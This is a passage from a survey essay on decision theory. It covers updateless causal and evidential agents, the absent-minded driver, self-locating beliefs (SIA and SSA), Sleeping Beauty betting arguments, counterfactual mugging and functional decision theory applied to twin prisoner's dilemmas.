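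Updateless CDT and EDT agents both refuse here, because their policy influences what the researcher does. They can choose differently if the researcher makes the prediction from a copy of the agent's original source code. Soares and Fallenstein show that an updateless CDT agent then pays, because its choice can't affect what the copy does. An updateless EDT agent would refuse, provided that its choice of policy is still evidence about the copy. This condition fails if the agent knows its own strategy too well. The same kind of self-knowledge led the EDT agents in Newcomb's problem to take both boxes.

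## Reaching the same policy by reasoning about which copy one is

An updateless agent gets the right answer in XOR blackmail and Torture by acting on the beliefs it held before it got the news. An agent that uses all its current evidence and chooses one act at a time can sometimes still do what the best advance policy prescribes, if it is unsure whether it is deciding for the first or second time, or whether it is the real agent or a predictor's simulation. Whether it does depends on its self-locating beliefs, meaning its beliefs about when it is deciding and which copy it is.

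### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, he needs to take the second exit from the highway, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and pays 0. If he passes both, he has to sleep in a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

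He therefore can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second. All he can choose in the bar is a probability p of continuing, which he will apply afresh at each exit. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Always continuing is worth 1, and tossing a coin at each exit is worth 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

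On the road, he may want to change his plan. Suppose he planned always to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so taking it seems to be worth 2, while continuing is worth 1. His plan now looks wrong, even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed. Randomising doesn't remove the problem. If he planned to continue with probability 2/3 and thinks it 60% likely that he is at the first exit, he would now prefer to continue with probability 1/3 from here on. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19.

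This way of revising the plan mixes CDT and EDT. The driver assumes that his new choice will also apply at the next exit, but that it has no bearing on what he did at an earlier one. Under CDT he would change only the present act, while under EDT he would treat his choice as evidence about both exits, including one he may already have passed.

### Two rules for locating oneself

To apply either theory, the driver needs a probability of being at the first exit, which two well-known rules can provide. The self-indication assumption (SIA) increases a possible world's weight in proportion to the number of moments in it that might be the present one. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) keeps each world's ordinary probability and divides it equally among those moments. The version of SSA used here counts only moments at which the agent has exactly its present evidence. It is the compartmentalized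 rule that John could use in Torture.

Suppose the driver's policy is to continue with probability 2/3. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so under SIA the probability that he is at the first exit is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Under SSA, trips that end at the first exit have probability 1/3, and the 2/3 probability of a longer trip is split equally between the two exits. The probability that he is at the first exit is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

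A CDT driver who uses SIA assumes that he will follow his policy at the other exit whatever he does now. He calculates:

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his policy. For any other p, the advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is positive when p is below 2/3 and negative when p is above it. He could therefore settle only on 2/3.

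An EDT driver who uses SSA treats his choice of p as evidence that he uses the same p at both exits. The trip that takes him home has probability p(1 − p), which he splits equally between its two moments, so the halves add up to p(1 − p) again. The same happens with the trip to the motel. He therefore values p at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar, and chooses p = 2/3.

The other two pairings do worse. Here is how often each driver continues, with the value of that policy as seen from the bar:

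| | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.67, worth 1.333 | 0.74, worth 1.316 |
| EDT | 0.53, worth 1.275 | 0.67, worth 1.333 |

A change in policy affects a long trip twice, because the driver makes two decisions during it. A CDT driver considers only one of them, and SIA compensates by doubling the weight of long trips. An EDT driver already considers both decisions, so if he also uses SIA, he double-counts long trips. A CDT driver who uses SSA doesn't make the adjustment.

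Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. They found some appeal both in the idea that the driver's other self will stick to the plan whatever he does now and in the idea that it will make the same choice he does.

### Memoryless Cartesian environments

The driver's case is an instance of a general result, which Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) sets out. UDT is updateless decision theory, which here means choosing in advance the policy with the highest expected utility. A memoryless Cartesian environment consists of a set of states, including a starting state, and rules for what the agent observes in each state and how its acts lead from one state to the next. The process ends in one of several terminal states, each with a utility. The agent remembers nothing, so its policy can depend only on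 its present observation. Newcomb's problem fits this description if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because the agent and the copy then apply the same policy in two states.

Suppose an agent that sees observation o shifts a little probability from act a to act b. The advance value of its policy then changes in proportion to

Σ_s f(s) × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)].

The sum covers every state s in which the agent sees o. The term f(s) is the expected number of visits to s, and Q(s, a) is the expected utility of doing a once in s and following the policy everywhere else. SIA makes the probability of being in s proportional to f(s), and CDT values the act in s at Q(s, a). Up to a positive factor, the sum is therefore the amount by which a CDT agent with SIA prefers b to a. If such an agent preferred b to an act that its policy sometimes selects, a small shift towards b would improve the policy,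 so the policy wouldn't be optimal. In the driver's case, the slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p. Dividing this by the expected number of exits he reaches, 1 + p, gives the difference in expected utility between continuing and exiting that he calculates on the road.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved essentially the same result in 1997, as a commenter on Taylor's post noted. In another comment, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld gave a parallel result for EDT with SSA. His EDT agent supposes that it does the same act every time it sees o, and that its policy for all other observations stays the same. It then ranks acts as it would have ranked the corresponding policies in advance, so it too is willing to follow the best policy. When asked why his agent splits up each world's probability and then adds it back together, Oesterheld replied that the step makes no mathematical sense and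 is there only because an EDT agent is supposed to have self-locating beliefs. EDT with SSA is therefore much closer to simply choosing a policy in advance than CDT with SIA is.

### The agent as the predictor's simulation

These results give causalists a way to take one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor who simulates the agent to decide whether to fill the opaque box. The agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

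The method also works for less reliable predictors. A predictor that is right 75% of the time might toss a coin, then run a simulation if it lands tails and fill the box at random if it lands heads. The agent makes one decision after heads and two after tails, so SIA gives it a 1/3 chance of being the simulation and SSA a 1/4 chance. Either probability is high enough for CDT to recommend taking one box.

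A similar doubt would help the CDT agent facing a blackmailer who uses a copy of the agent to predict its response. The blackmailer releases a virus that would cost the agent $150 million, but only if the copy would pay $100 million to stop it. If the agent might itself be the copy, refusing could prevent the release. An agent that considers both possibilities equally likely refuses, because refusing saves $100 million if it is the copy and loses $50 million if it isn't.

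This reasoning assumes that the simulation cares about the real agent's money, and that the agent could really be a simulation. A predictor who reads a brain scan may not run anything that could wonder whether it is simulated. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act as it does, whatever it is made of. Many causalists will find this too broad, since it makes the agent doubt that it is standing in front of two real boxes merely because somebody has predicted it well.

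A set of simulations can reproduce a predictor exactly only if the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's policy through a certain kind of polynomial, as it does when the predictor runs a fixed number of simulations and responds to the results. Simulations can approximate any continuous dependence, and the paper's other methods extend to any smooth one. All of these methods fail if the dependence is discontinuous, as it is with a predictor who fills the box only if one-boxing is the more likely act. The paper shows that for some discontinuous dependences, no reasonable self-locating beliefs will always lead CDT to accept the best advance policy.

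### CDT=EDT=UDT

In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski revised his view using the work of Taylor and Oesterheld. His 2017 theorem assumed a causal graph in which the agent's observations feed into its beliefs. An agent in such a graph takes whatever it observes to be true, so it can't see a full box and still suspect that it is in a simulation where the box isn't real. Demski began to question this assumption because of transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. Taylor's framework allows the agent to have this suspicion, and Demski came to think it a better way to represent decision problems in general.

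He summed up the result as "CDT+SIA = EDT+SSA = UDT", or CDT=EDT=UDT for short. On this view, the right self-locating rule depends on the agent's decision theory, and an agent with the right pairing doesn't have to reason from an earlier standpoint. That would undermine the separate roles that his original conjecture gave to conditional expected utility and the updateless perspective.

However, the equals signs overstate the result. Taylor proved only that the best advance policy satisfies CDT with SIA, and she notes in her post that other policies may satisfy it too. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, showed how bad those policies can be by changing the driver's payoffs. In his version, the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the end of the road 2. The driver should always continue, which guarantees him 2. But suppose his policy is always to exit. Then he knows he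 is at the first exit, where leaving gives him 1. If he continued, he would reach the second exit, leave there as his policy prescribes, and get 0. CDT with SIA therefore gives him no reason to change his policy.

The policy's advance value is now 1 − p + 2p², which falls as p rises from 0 to 1/4 and then climbs. A driver using CDT with SIA considers only the slope at his present policy. If that policy is to always exit, he keeps it, because any small increase in p lowers the value. He would even keep p = 1/4, the worst policy, because the slope there is zero. A driver using EDT with SSA avoids this problem because he assumes he will act the same way at both exits. He therefore compares 1, the value of always exiting, with 2, the value of always continuing, and continues.

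Cooper and colleagues found a similar result in a prisoners' dilemma. Dorothea's twin, Theodora, decides twice without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, it is as though she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. Her best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, satisfies CDT with SIA. Always defecting also satisfies it, as does cooperating about 36% of the time, which is her worst possible policy.

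Wei Dai ranked the three theories by how well they coordinate an agent's decisions. CDT with SIA can fail to coordinate even decisions that follow the same observation. EDT with SSA coordinates those, but not decisions that follow different observations. Suppose an agent wakes once in a red room and once in a green room, and each time presses a left or right button without remembering the other occasion. It gets 2 for pressing left both times, 1 for pressing right both times, and nothing otherwise. If its policy is to press right in both rooms, switching to left only in the red room would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Oesterheld's EDT agent holds its green-room act fixed while it considers the red one, so it keeps pressing right. An agent that chose its whole policy in advance would press left both times.

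Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, state the ranking as a theorem. Every policy that is best in advance is stable under EDT with SSA, and every policy that is stable under EDT with SSA is stable under CDT with SIA. Neither statement holds in reverse. If an agent can never face the same observation twice in one run, the same policies are stable under both. The weaker conditions are still useful in practice because finding the best advance policy is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known or expected. One can instead look for a policy that is stable under CDT with SIA by improving a policy in small steps.

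Demski agreed with Wei Dai and added notes to his post saying the equation was wrong. He no longer endorses the post's general direction, though he stands by most of its specific observations and would be glad if someone made the approach work.

### Betting on Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have tested the same pairings by asking which ones lose money. Their usual example is Sleeping Beauty, who goes to sleep on Sunday before experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. "Halfers" say that when she wakes she should assign heads a probability of 1/2, as SSA implies, and "thirders" say 1/3, as SIA implies.

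A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can bet 15 at even odds on tails, and each time she wakes, she can bet 10 at even odds on heads. If she takes every bet, she wins 10 and loses 15 after heads, and wins 15 and loses 20 after tails, so she loses 5 overall either way.

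A halfer who follows CDT regards each of these bets as fair, and a tiny bonus would make her accept them. A halfer who follows EDT refuses the waking bet. If she takes it now, she expects to take it at any other waking too, so she compares a gain of 10 after heads with a loss of 20 after tails.

Other bets catch thirders who follow EDT. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty can bet 25 at even odds on heads, and that each time she wakes she can take a bet that wins 10 after tails and loses 30 after heads. Taking everything again leaves her 5 down either way. The four possible Beauties value the two waking bets as follows:

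| | Waking bet on heads | Waking bet on tails |
|---|---|---|
| CDT and 1/2 | 0 | −10 |
| CDT and 1/3 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| EDT and 1/2 | −5 | −5 |
| EDT and 1/3 | −10 | +3.33 |

Only the two pairings that served the driver well refuse both bets. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argued on such grounds that causalists should be thirders and evidentialists halfers. Briggs's paper of 2010 went further and proved that both of these pairings are safe from Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and a range of variants. Let N be the number of times Beauty wakes in a world W, and X the amount that a bet pays her there each time. An evidentialist halfer multiplies the payoff by N, because she expects to bet the same way at each waking. A causalist thirder multiplies the probability of W by N. Both therefore accept a bet if

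Σ_W Pr(W) × N × X > 0,

where Pr(W) is the probability of W on Sunday.

This proof covers bets that pay the same amount at each waking, whatever Beauty does at the others. It doesn't show that a causalist thirder is safe from a sure loss when the payoff depends on how her decisions combine. If we subtract 1.5 from each of Wei Dai's payoffs, a driver who always exits is certain to lose 0.5, although always continuing would have guaranteed a gain of 0.5.

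The bets also don't settle which pairing to adopt. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers against Hitchcock's bets by arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for Beauty's problem. A causalist can use the same bets to argue that 1/2 is the wrong answer. Philosophers are still looking for arguments about the probability that don't depend on betting. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams before she wakes. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2, and she has to lower it when she learns that she has been woken today. The argument uses only principles that halfers who follow David Lewis accept. But "double halfers", who stay at 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday, hold the version of SSA that suits EDT, so the argument doesn't by itself force an evidentialist to give up 1/2.

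### White rooms and black rooms

Conitzer found a case in which an evidentialist loses money even if she is a halfer. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and again forgets the first waking. One fair coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second coin determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

Before the experiment she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if that coin landed on "opposite". If she takes every bet, her gains and losses are:

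| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Both theories recommend the first bet, which is worth 1 on average. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. It may be Monday, with either grey or black to follow, or it may be Tuesday after a black Monday. Halfers and thirders both consider these three possibilities equally likely, since each world contains exactly one white waking. She therefore gives "opposite" a probability of 2/3. Under CDT the second bet is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she refuses it.

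Under EDT, taking the bet in a white room is strong evidence that she also takes it in a black room, because the two situations are symmetrical. She therefore expects to win 18 in total if the coin landed on "opposite". The bet is now worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she takes it. By symmetry she also takes it in a black room, and she loses 2 overall whatever happens.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of cases. A Beauty in a white room counts the money she would win in a black room, but seeing white walls has already ruled out the one world in which betting in a black room loses. SSA can't correct this because it balances EDT's double counting only among indistinguishable moments, and the white and black wakings are alike but distinguishable. Isaacs and Levinstein similarly rely on moments that are alike but distinguishable when they add bright and dim lights to Torture.

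An evidentialist can't easily deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. Someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left will expect her to be kind to people on her right. Conitzer adds that Beauty could have had a brain examination showing that room colour has no influence on her decisions, and that the bets still work if she is only 99% sure that she would choose alike in both rooms. Oesterheld's result in effect assumes, as he acknowledged, that the choice in one room is not evidence about the choice in the other, and it doesn't hold without that assumption.

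Oesterheld suggested that an agent should instead identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with it. Beauty would then treat white and black wakings as the same when locating herself. She would assign "opposite" probability 1/2, value the bet at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, and refuse it. But she would have to ignore the colour of the walls in front of her. Conitzer considers a similar way of grouping the wakings and objects that it is hard to justify leaving out the grey room, except by pointing to the bets on offer, which shouldn't affect what Beauty believes about the coin.

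Memory loss isn't essential to the case either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account, one waking in white rooms and the other in black. Each remembers everything that has happened to her, and together they lose the same 2. Two people who jointly lose money are less clearly irrational than one person who does, but the twins want exactly the same thing. The original bookmaker has no unfair advantage, because he needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can also see. A single bookmaker dealing with both twins would know more than either of them, so Conitzer gives each twin her own bookmaker and has the bookmakers share an account too. Conitzer calls the result a serious blow to EDT, but grants that it doesn't extend to cases where an act is evidence about a lesion or a demon's decision instead of about the agent's other choices.

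Because of the colours, an evidentialist who updates faces an awkward choice. If she treats her acts in different rooms as unrelated, she avoids Conitzer's loss but may keep pressing the right-hand button for 1 when she could have had 2. If she treats them as related, she presses left and gets the 2 but also takes Conitzer's bet. CDT with SIA refuses the bet but can get stuck pressing the right-hand button. An EDT agent that chooses its whole policy before waking does well in both cases, because it values a policy of taking the second bet at −3 and a policy of pressing left at 2.

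## How far back to stand, and what is left for counterfactuals to do

In the cases so far, the story gives the earlier moment at which an updateless agent chooses: before the letter, before the first light, or before Beauty goes to sleep. Other stories give several such moments, or none, and the agent's answer can then depend on which one it uses. Once it has picked a moment, it still has to decide whether to rate policies by conditional or causal expected utility.

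### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posed the following problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a stock character in these discussions, is an honest being that predicts people's choices extremely well. It tells an agent that a fair coin it just tossed landed tails, and it asks for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. The agent hadn't heard of the game before and will never meet Omega again.

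Once the agent knows the result, EDT and CDT agree. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, because the coin has landed tails whatever the agent does. Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

Policy of paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Policy of refusing: $0

Updateless EDT and updateless CDT therefore both pay, as long as Omega makes its prediction after the agent has chosen its policy.

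In XOR blackmail, choosing in advance only led EDT to the answer CDT gives anyway. Here it leads to an answer that neither theory gives after the news, and the agent hands over money knowing it will get nothing in return. Anyone who relies on advance choice to fix EDT's problems has to accept this result or explain why it doesn't follow. An EDT agent pays the extortioner and refuses Omega if it chooses after the news, and does the reverse if it chooses beforehand. A CDT agent refuses both without choosing in advance, so someone who would rather keep the money in both cases has a reason to prefer CDT.

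### For and against paying

One commenter on Nesov's post argued for paying by imagining that Omega instead said it would have given the agent $10,000, but had predicted that the agent would refuse to pay $100. The agent would then wish it were someone who pays. Before the toss, that message was as likely as the request for $100, and being someone who pays means handing over the money when Omega asks.

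Another commenter offered a more familiar story. A man is out when a lottery company calls at his house with the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize. A neighbour spends $100 on one for him, and it loses. Many people would feel they owed the neighbour $100, even though paying it wins them nothing. Others replied that the neighbour is a friend whose goodwill is worth keeping. The story also leaves open whether the neighbour would have kept a winning ticket if the man were unwilling to pay for a losing one.

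In a symmetrical version of the game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. Agents who always pay are certain to end up with $9,900, and agents who always refuse get nothing. But an EDT agent may get this money without choosing in advance. If its choice after tails is good evidence of what it would have done after heads, it will pay even after seeing the coin. This evidence doesn't help in Nesov's version, where the prize is available only after heads.

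The argument for refusing to pay is that the agent knows the coin landed tails. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) describes two reasons an agent might pay despite knowing this. It might believe that the heads world also exists and care what happens there, or it might suspect that it is a simulation Omega is running to make its prediction. Nesov tries to rule out the first reason by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse. The second doesn't fit well with an honest Omega, since Omega would be telling a simulated agent that the coin came up tails when it hasn't really done so.

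Another argument for paying is that refusing is inconsistent. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, makes this complaint about both CDT and EDT, because their followers refuse Omega but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a commenter replied that an agent can refuse without being inconsistent. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It knows that it would refuse, so it never plans to pay and never departs from a plan. Wei Dai answered that, before hearing the result, such a chooser would still turn itself into an agent that pays, if it could. That is a good reason to commit beforehand, but it doesn't show that an agent that didn't commit should pay.

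*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the whole matter as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. This makes paying easier to understand, since people do keep promises that have become inconvenient. But in Nesov's story, the past self never made a promise, because it hadn't heard of the game.

The advance calculation also puts no limit on what Omega can ask for. Commenters imagined an Omega that would have revealed how to build safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, and that now asks the agent to murder fifteen people. One replied that the agent is more likely to have gone mad than to have received such an offer. Others pointed out that this avoids the question of what to do if the offer is real.

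### A way to refuse both

Demski's *Coherent Care* otherwise argues for updateless choice, but it allows an agent to refuse to pay. Demski suggests that an agent can be uncertain about what it cares about as well as about what is true. An agent that wants money only in the real world could count the result of the toss as uncertainty about what it cares about. It would then treat the heads world and the tails world like two people with different interests. Its policy only has to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better in one of these worlds without doing worse in the other. Paying loses $100 after tails and gains $10,000 after heads, so paying and refusing are both Pareto-optimal, and the agent may refuse. Demski says the details aren't settled.

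The same test gives the right answer about the termite letter. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying loses $1,000 if there are no termites and gains nothing if there are, so it isn't Pareto-optimal. An evidentialist could therefore keep the money in both cases without using any causal notions.

However, the result depends on how the agent divides up the possible worlds. In Newcomb's problem, it could divide them by whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes would then be better by $1,000 in each group, so the test would require the causalist's answer. The test therefore needs a rule for which facts the agent may use to divide the worlds. CDT would allow any fact the agent can't influence, but that rule reintroduces causation.

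### Which earlier moment?

Nesov gets the figure of $4,950 by assigning heads a probability of one half, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where that probability comes from. It is the right probability for someone who has heard the rules but not the result of the toss. Nesov's agent is never in that position, because it learns both at once. Before then, it had no particular reason to expect Omega.

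This matters because other beings might reward the opposite policy. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let *a* be the agent's initial probability of playing Omega's game and *b* that of meeting No-mega. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × *a*, and one of refusing is worth $10,000 × *b*. Paying is better only if playing Omega's game is more than about 2.02 times as likely as meeting No-mega.

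| What the agent knows when it chooses | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Neither the game nor the result | Pay if *a* is more than 2.02 × *b* |
| The game but not the result | Pay |
| The game and the result | Refuse |

Defenders of paying replied that the problem says Omega exists, whereas No-mega is only a possibility. But an agent that chooses from the first row can't use the fact that Omega has appeared. A better reply is that there might equally be a being that rewards people who would pay Omega, and this possibility could offset No-mega. Whether the two cancel out depends on the agent's prior probabilities, and nobody has said what those should be.

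Updateless choice needs information beyond the agent's current beliefs, which Demski counts as a real disadvantage in *Coherent Care*. He treats a decision problem as a process that asks the agent what it would do, perhaps several times and perhaps only hypothetically, and then produces a result. Omega and No-mega can both ask about exactly the same situation, in which the coin has landed tails and Omega wants $100. The agent does best to pay if Omega is asking and refuse if No-mega is. A rule that considers only the agent's beliefs in that situation can't get both right. An updateless agent can do well in either game, but only if it has a suitable prior. EDT and CDT don't need this extra information, although CDT needs causal information instead.

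Soto thinks the choice of prior causes further trouble when agents deal with each other. A commenter on his post discusses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If a driver always swerves for an opponent who is committed to driving on, others can exploit this by committing first. A driver who never swerves can't be exploited this way, but two such drivers will crash. The better policy depends on what a driver initially believes about the others, so two updateless drivers with different priors may each choose a policy that looks good to them and then crash.

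Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because they respond to whatever they learn as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that these agents can learn, but argued that the past self still has to decide which information should affect its later acts, and that no way of deciding this is best for every prior.

### Conditionals or interventions on the policy

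Suppose the agent has settled on a standpoint, and write Pr₀ for its probabilities there. The formulas for single acts then carry over to policies, with K now standing for everything that the choice of policy doesn't influence:

Updateless EDT: V₀(π) = Σ_K Pr₀(K | π) × Σ_C Pr₀(C | K, π) × u(K, C, π)

Updateless CDT: U₀(π) = Σ_K Pr₀(K) × Σ_C Pr₀(C | K, π) × u(K, C, π)

Each agent chooses the policy with the highest value. The two agents can disagree only if the choice of policy is evidence about something it doesn't influence, such as a prediction somebody has already made.

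*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* gives an example. Two agents begin as followers of CDT and EDT and later become updateless. Omega then approaches each of them with the coin game, but says that it made its prediction before they changed. Let q be the initial probability that Omega predicted payment. Updateless CDT uses the same q for both policies:

Policy of paying: 0.5 × q × $10,000 − $50

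Policy of refusing: 0.5 × q × $10,000

It therefore refuses. Updateless EDT lets q depend on the policy. If the probability that Omega predicted payment is r₁ given a policy of paying and r₀ given a policy of refusing, paying is better whenever $5,000 × (r₁ − r₀) is more than $50, which means whenever r₁ is more than one percentage point higher than r₀.

An evidentialist will find it odd that updateless CDT pays if Omega studied the agent on Tuesday, after it chose its policy, but refuses if Omega studied it just as accurately on Monday, before the choice. A causalist will answer that the date matters because the choice of policy could affect only what Omega found on Tuesday. This is their dispute about Newcomb's problem again, now applied to the choice of policy, so choosing in advance doesn't settle it.

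### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Copies raise the same issue without a predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent and her psychological twin, who reason in the same way but sit in separate rooms and cannot influence each other. Each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

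These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of the opaque box. According to the paper, Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. EDT cooperates and CDT defects. Updateless CDT cooperates if the agent was copied after she chose her policy, because that policy shaped both choices, and defects if she was copied before. Updateless EDT cooperates in both cases, provided that the agent's policy is still evidence about her twin's.

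Yudkowsky and Soares think that the agent should cooperate whenever the copying took place, but they don't want her to treat her choice merely as evidence. Their functional decision theory (FDT) has her intervene on the output of the mathematical function she computes when she decides. If f is that function and x its input, FDT chooses the act *a* with the highest

E(U | do(f(x) = a)).

Both twins compute f, so the causal graph has an arrow from f(x) to each twin's choice. Setting f(x) to "cooperate" makes them both cooperate.

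The paper compares this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even though neither affects the other and their designs may differ. Someone who asks what would follow if the sum had a different answer should suppose that both displays change. Similarly, an agent that asks what would follow if its own function returned "defect" should suppose that its twin defects too.

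FDT uses an intervention here because conditioning would also bring in correlations unrelated to the function. A predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a model of the agent's reasoning, so its prediction depends on f(x), and an FDT agent takes one box. The smoking lesion problem contains no such model, so the agent smokes, since it gives cancer the same probability either way.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent can't consistently choose both to one-box and to smoke. To show that the problems differ, *Functional Decision Theory* describes a CDT agent that is offered two binding commitments. The agent would commit to one-boxing before the predictor studies it, because this makes it more likely to get the million. But it would refuse to commit to not smoking, however early the offer came, because that wouldn't prevent cancer.

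A causalist can accept this difference and still defect against the twin. *Coherent Care* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who points out that a causalist can say both that the right sort of person cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma and that defecting is the right act.

DiGiovanni raises a more basic worry about FDT in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. FDT requires an agent to think of itself as every copy of its algorithm, but to himself he seems to be just a human being. He allows that there may be good independent arguments for the algorithmic view, but objects to treating the fact that it leads to cooperation as a reason to adopt it.

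### Agents that are nearly alike

In FDT, intervening on one player's output changes the other's only if both compute the same function, and real agents will rarely be that similar. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers two agents that both try to follow an ideal updateless theory but can only approximate it. They use different shortcuts, so they compute different functions. The causal graph has an arrow from the ideal theory to each approximation but none between the approximations. Intervening on one agent's output therefore doesn't change the other's, and an FDT agent defects. Conditioning on the output gives a different answer, because one agent's action is evidence of what the ideal theory recommends, and so of what the other agent will do.

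For example, suppose each agent thinks it 50% likely that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, and each follows the recommendation with probability 0.9, independently of the other. Given that one cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Given that one defects, the probability is 0.18. With the payoffs above, the two options are worth:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
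|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the output | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| Intervening on the output | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The post argues that cooperation based on logical counterfactuals fails if the algorithms differ even slightly, whereas cooperation based on conditionals requires only that they be similar enough.

The post also discusses several ways to rescue FDT. One is that the agents might happen to use exactly the same approximation. If this happens with probability s, and their choices are otherwise independent, FDT recommends cooperating when s × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so a probability of just over 0.1% is enough. According to the post, exact matches are too rare for this to help, since there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory. Whether it helps also depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone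 defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing, s has to be more than one half.

Both agents might also follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems like this one and approximate it only in harder ones. The post replies that they would then have to agree on exactly which problems count as simple, because it treats a theory's advice for a whole set of situations as one large logical statement. This seems too strict, since two calculators that both add small numbers correctly will agree about 6288 + 1048 even if only one can handle very large numbers. A commenter made the related objection that logical nodes in a causal graph are practical tools for predicting what happens when agents decide, and that different agents may draw them differently.

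An agent might also reason as if it were the ideal theory itself, with the other player's approximation depending on its choice. This fails if both agents do it. Each expects the other to imagine being the ideal theory facing another ideal agent, and therefore to cooperate. Each then concludes that it can defect without affecting that cooperation, so both defect.

Updateless EDT isn't sure to cooperate either. Two agents that started from different principles and developed separately might be only weakly correlated. The post also requires that nothing screens off one agent's choice from the other's, and this is a bigger problem than it looks. Suppose the agents in the example work out that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. As in the tickle defence, once they know this common cause, each agent's own choice gives it no further evidence about the other's. Each now expects the other to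 cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever it does itself, so cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting $901,000. Conditioning then favours defecting too.

### Leaving mathematics open

These agents could recover the evidence by rating policies from a time when they didn't know what the ideal theory recommends. But that recommendation is a mathematical fact, which they learned by reasoning, not observation. Ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth probability 1, so an ordinary prior already includes it. An agent is logically updateless if its prior leaves some mathematical questions open and it follows the policy that was best by that prior, even after working out the answers.

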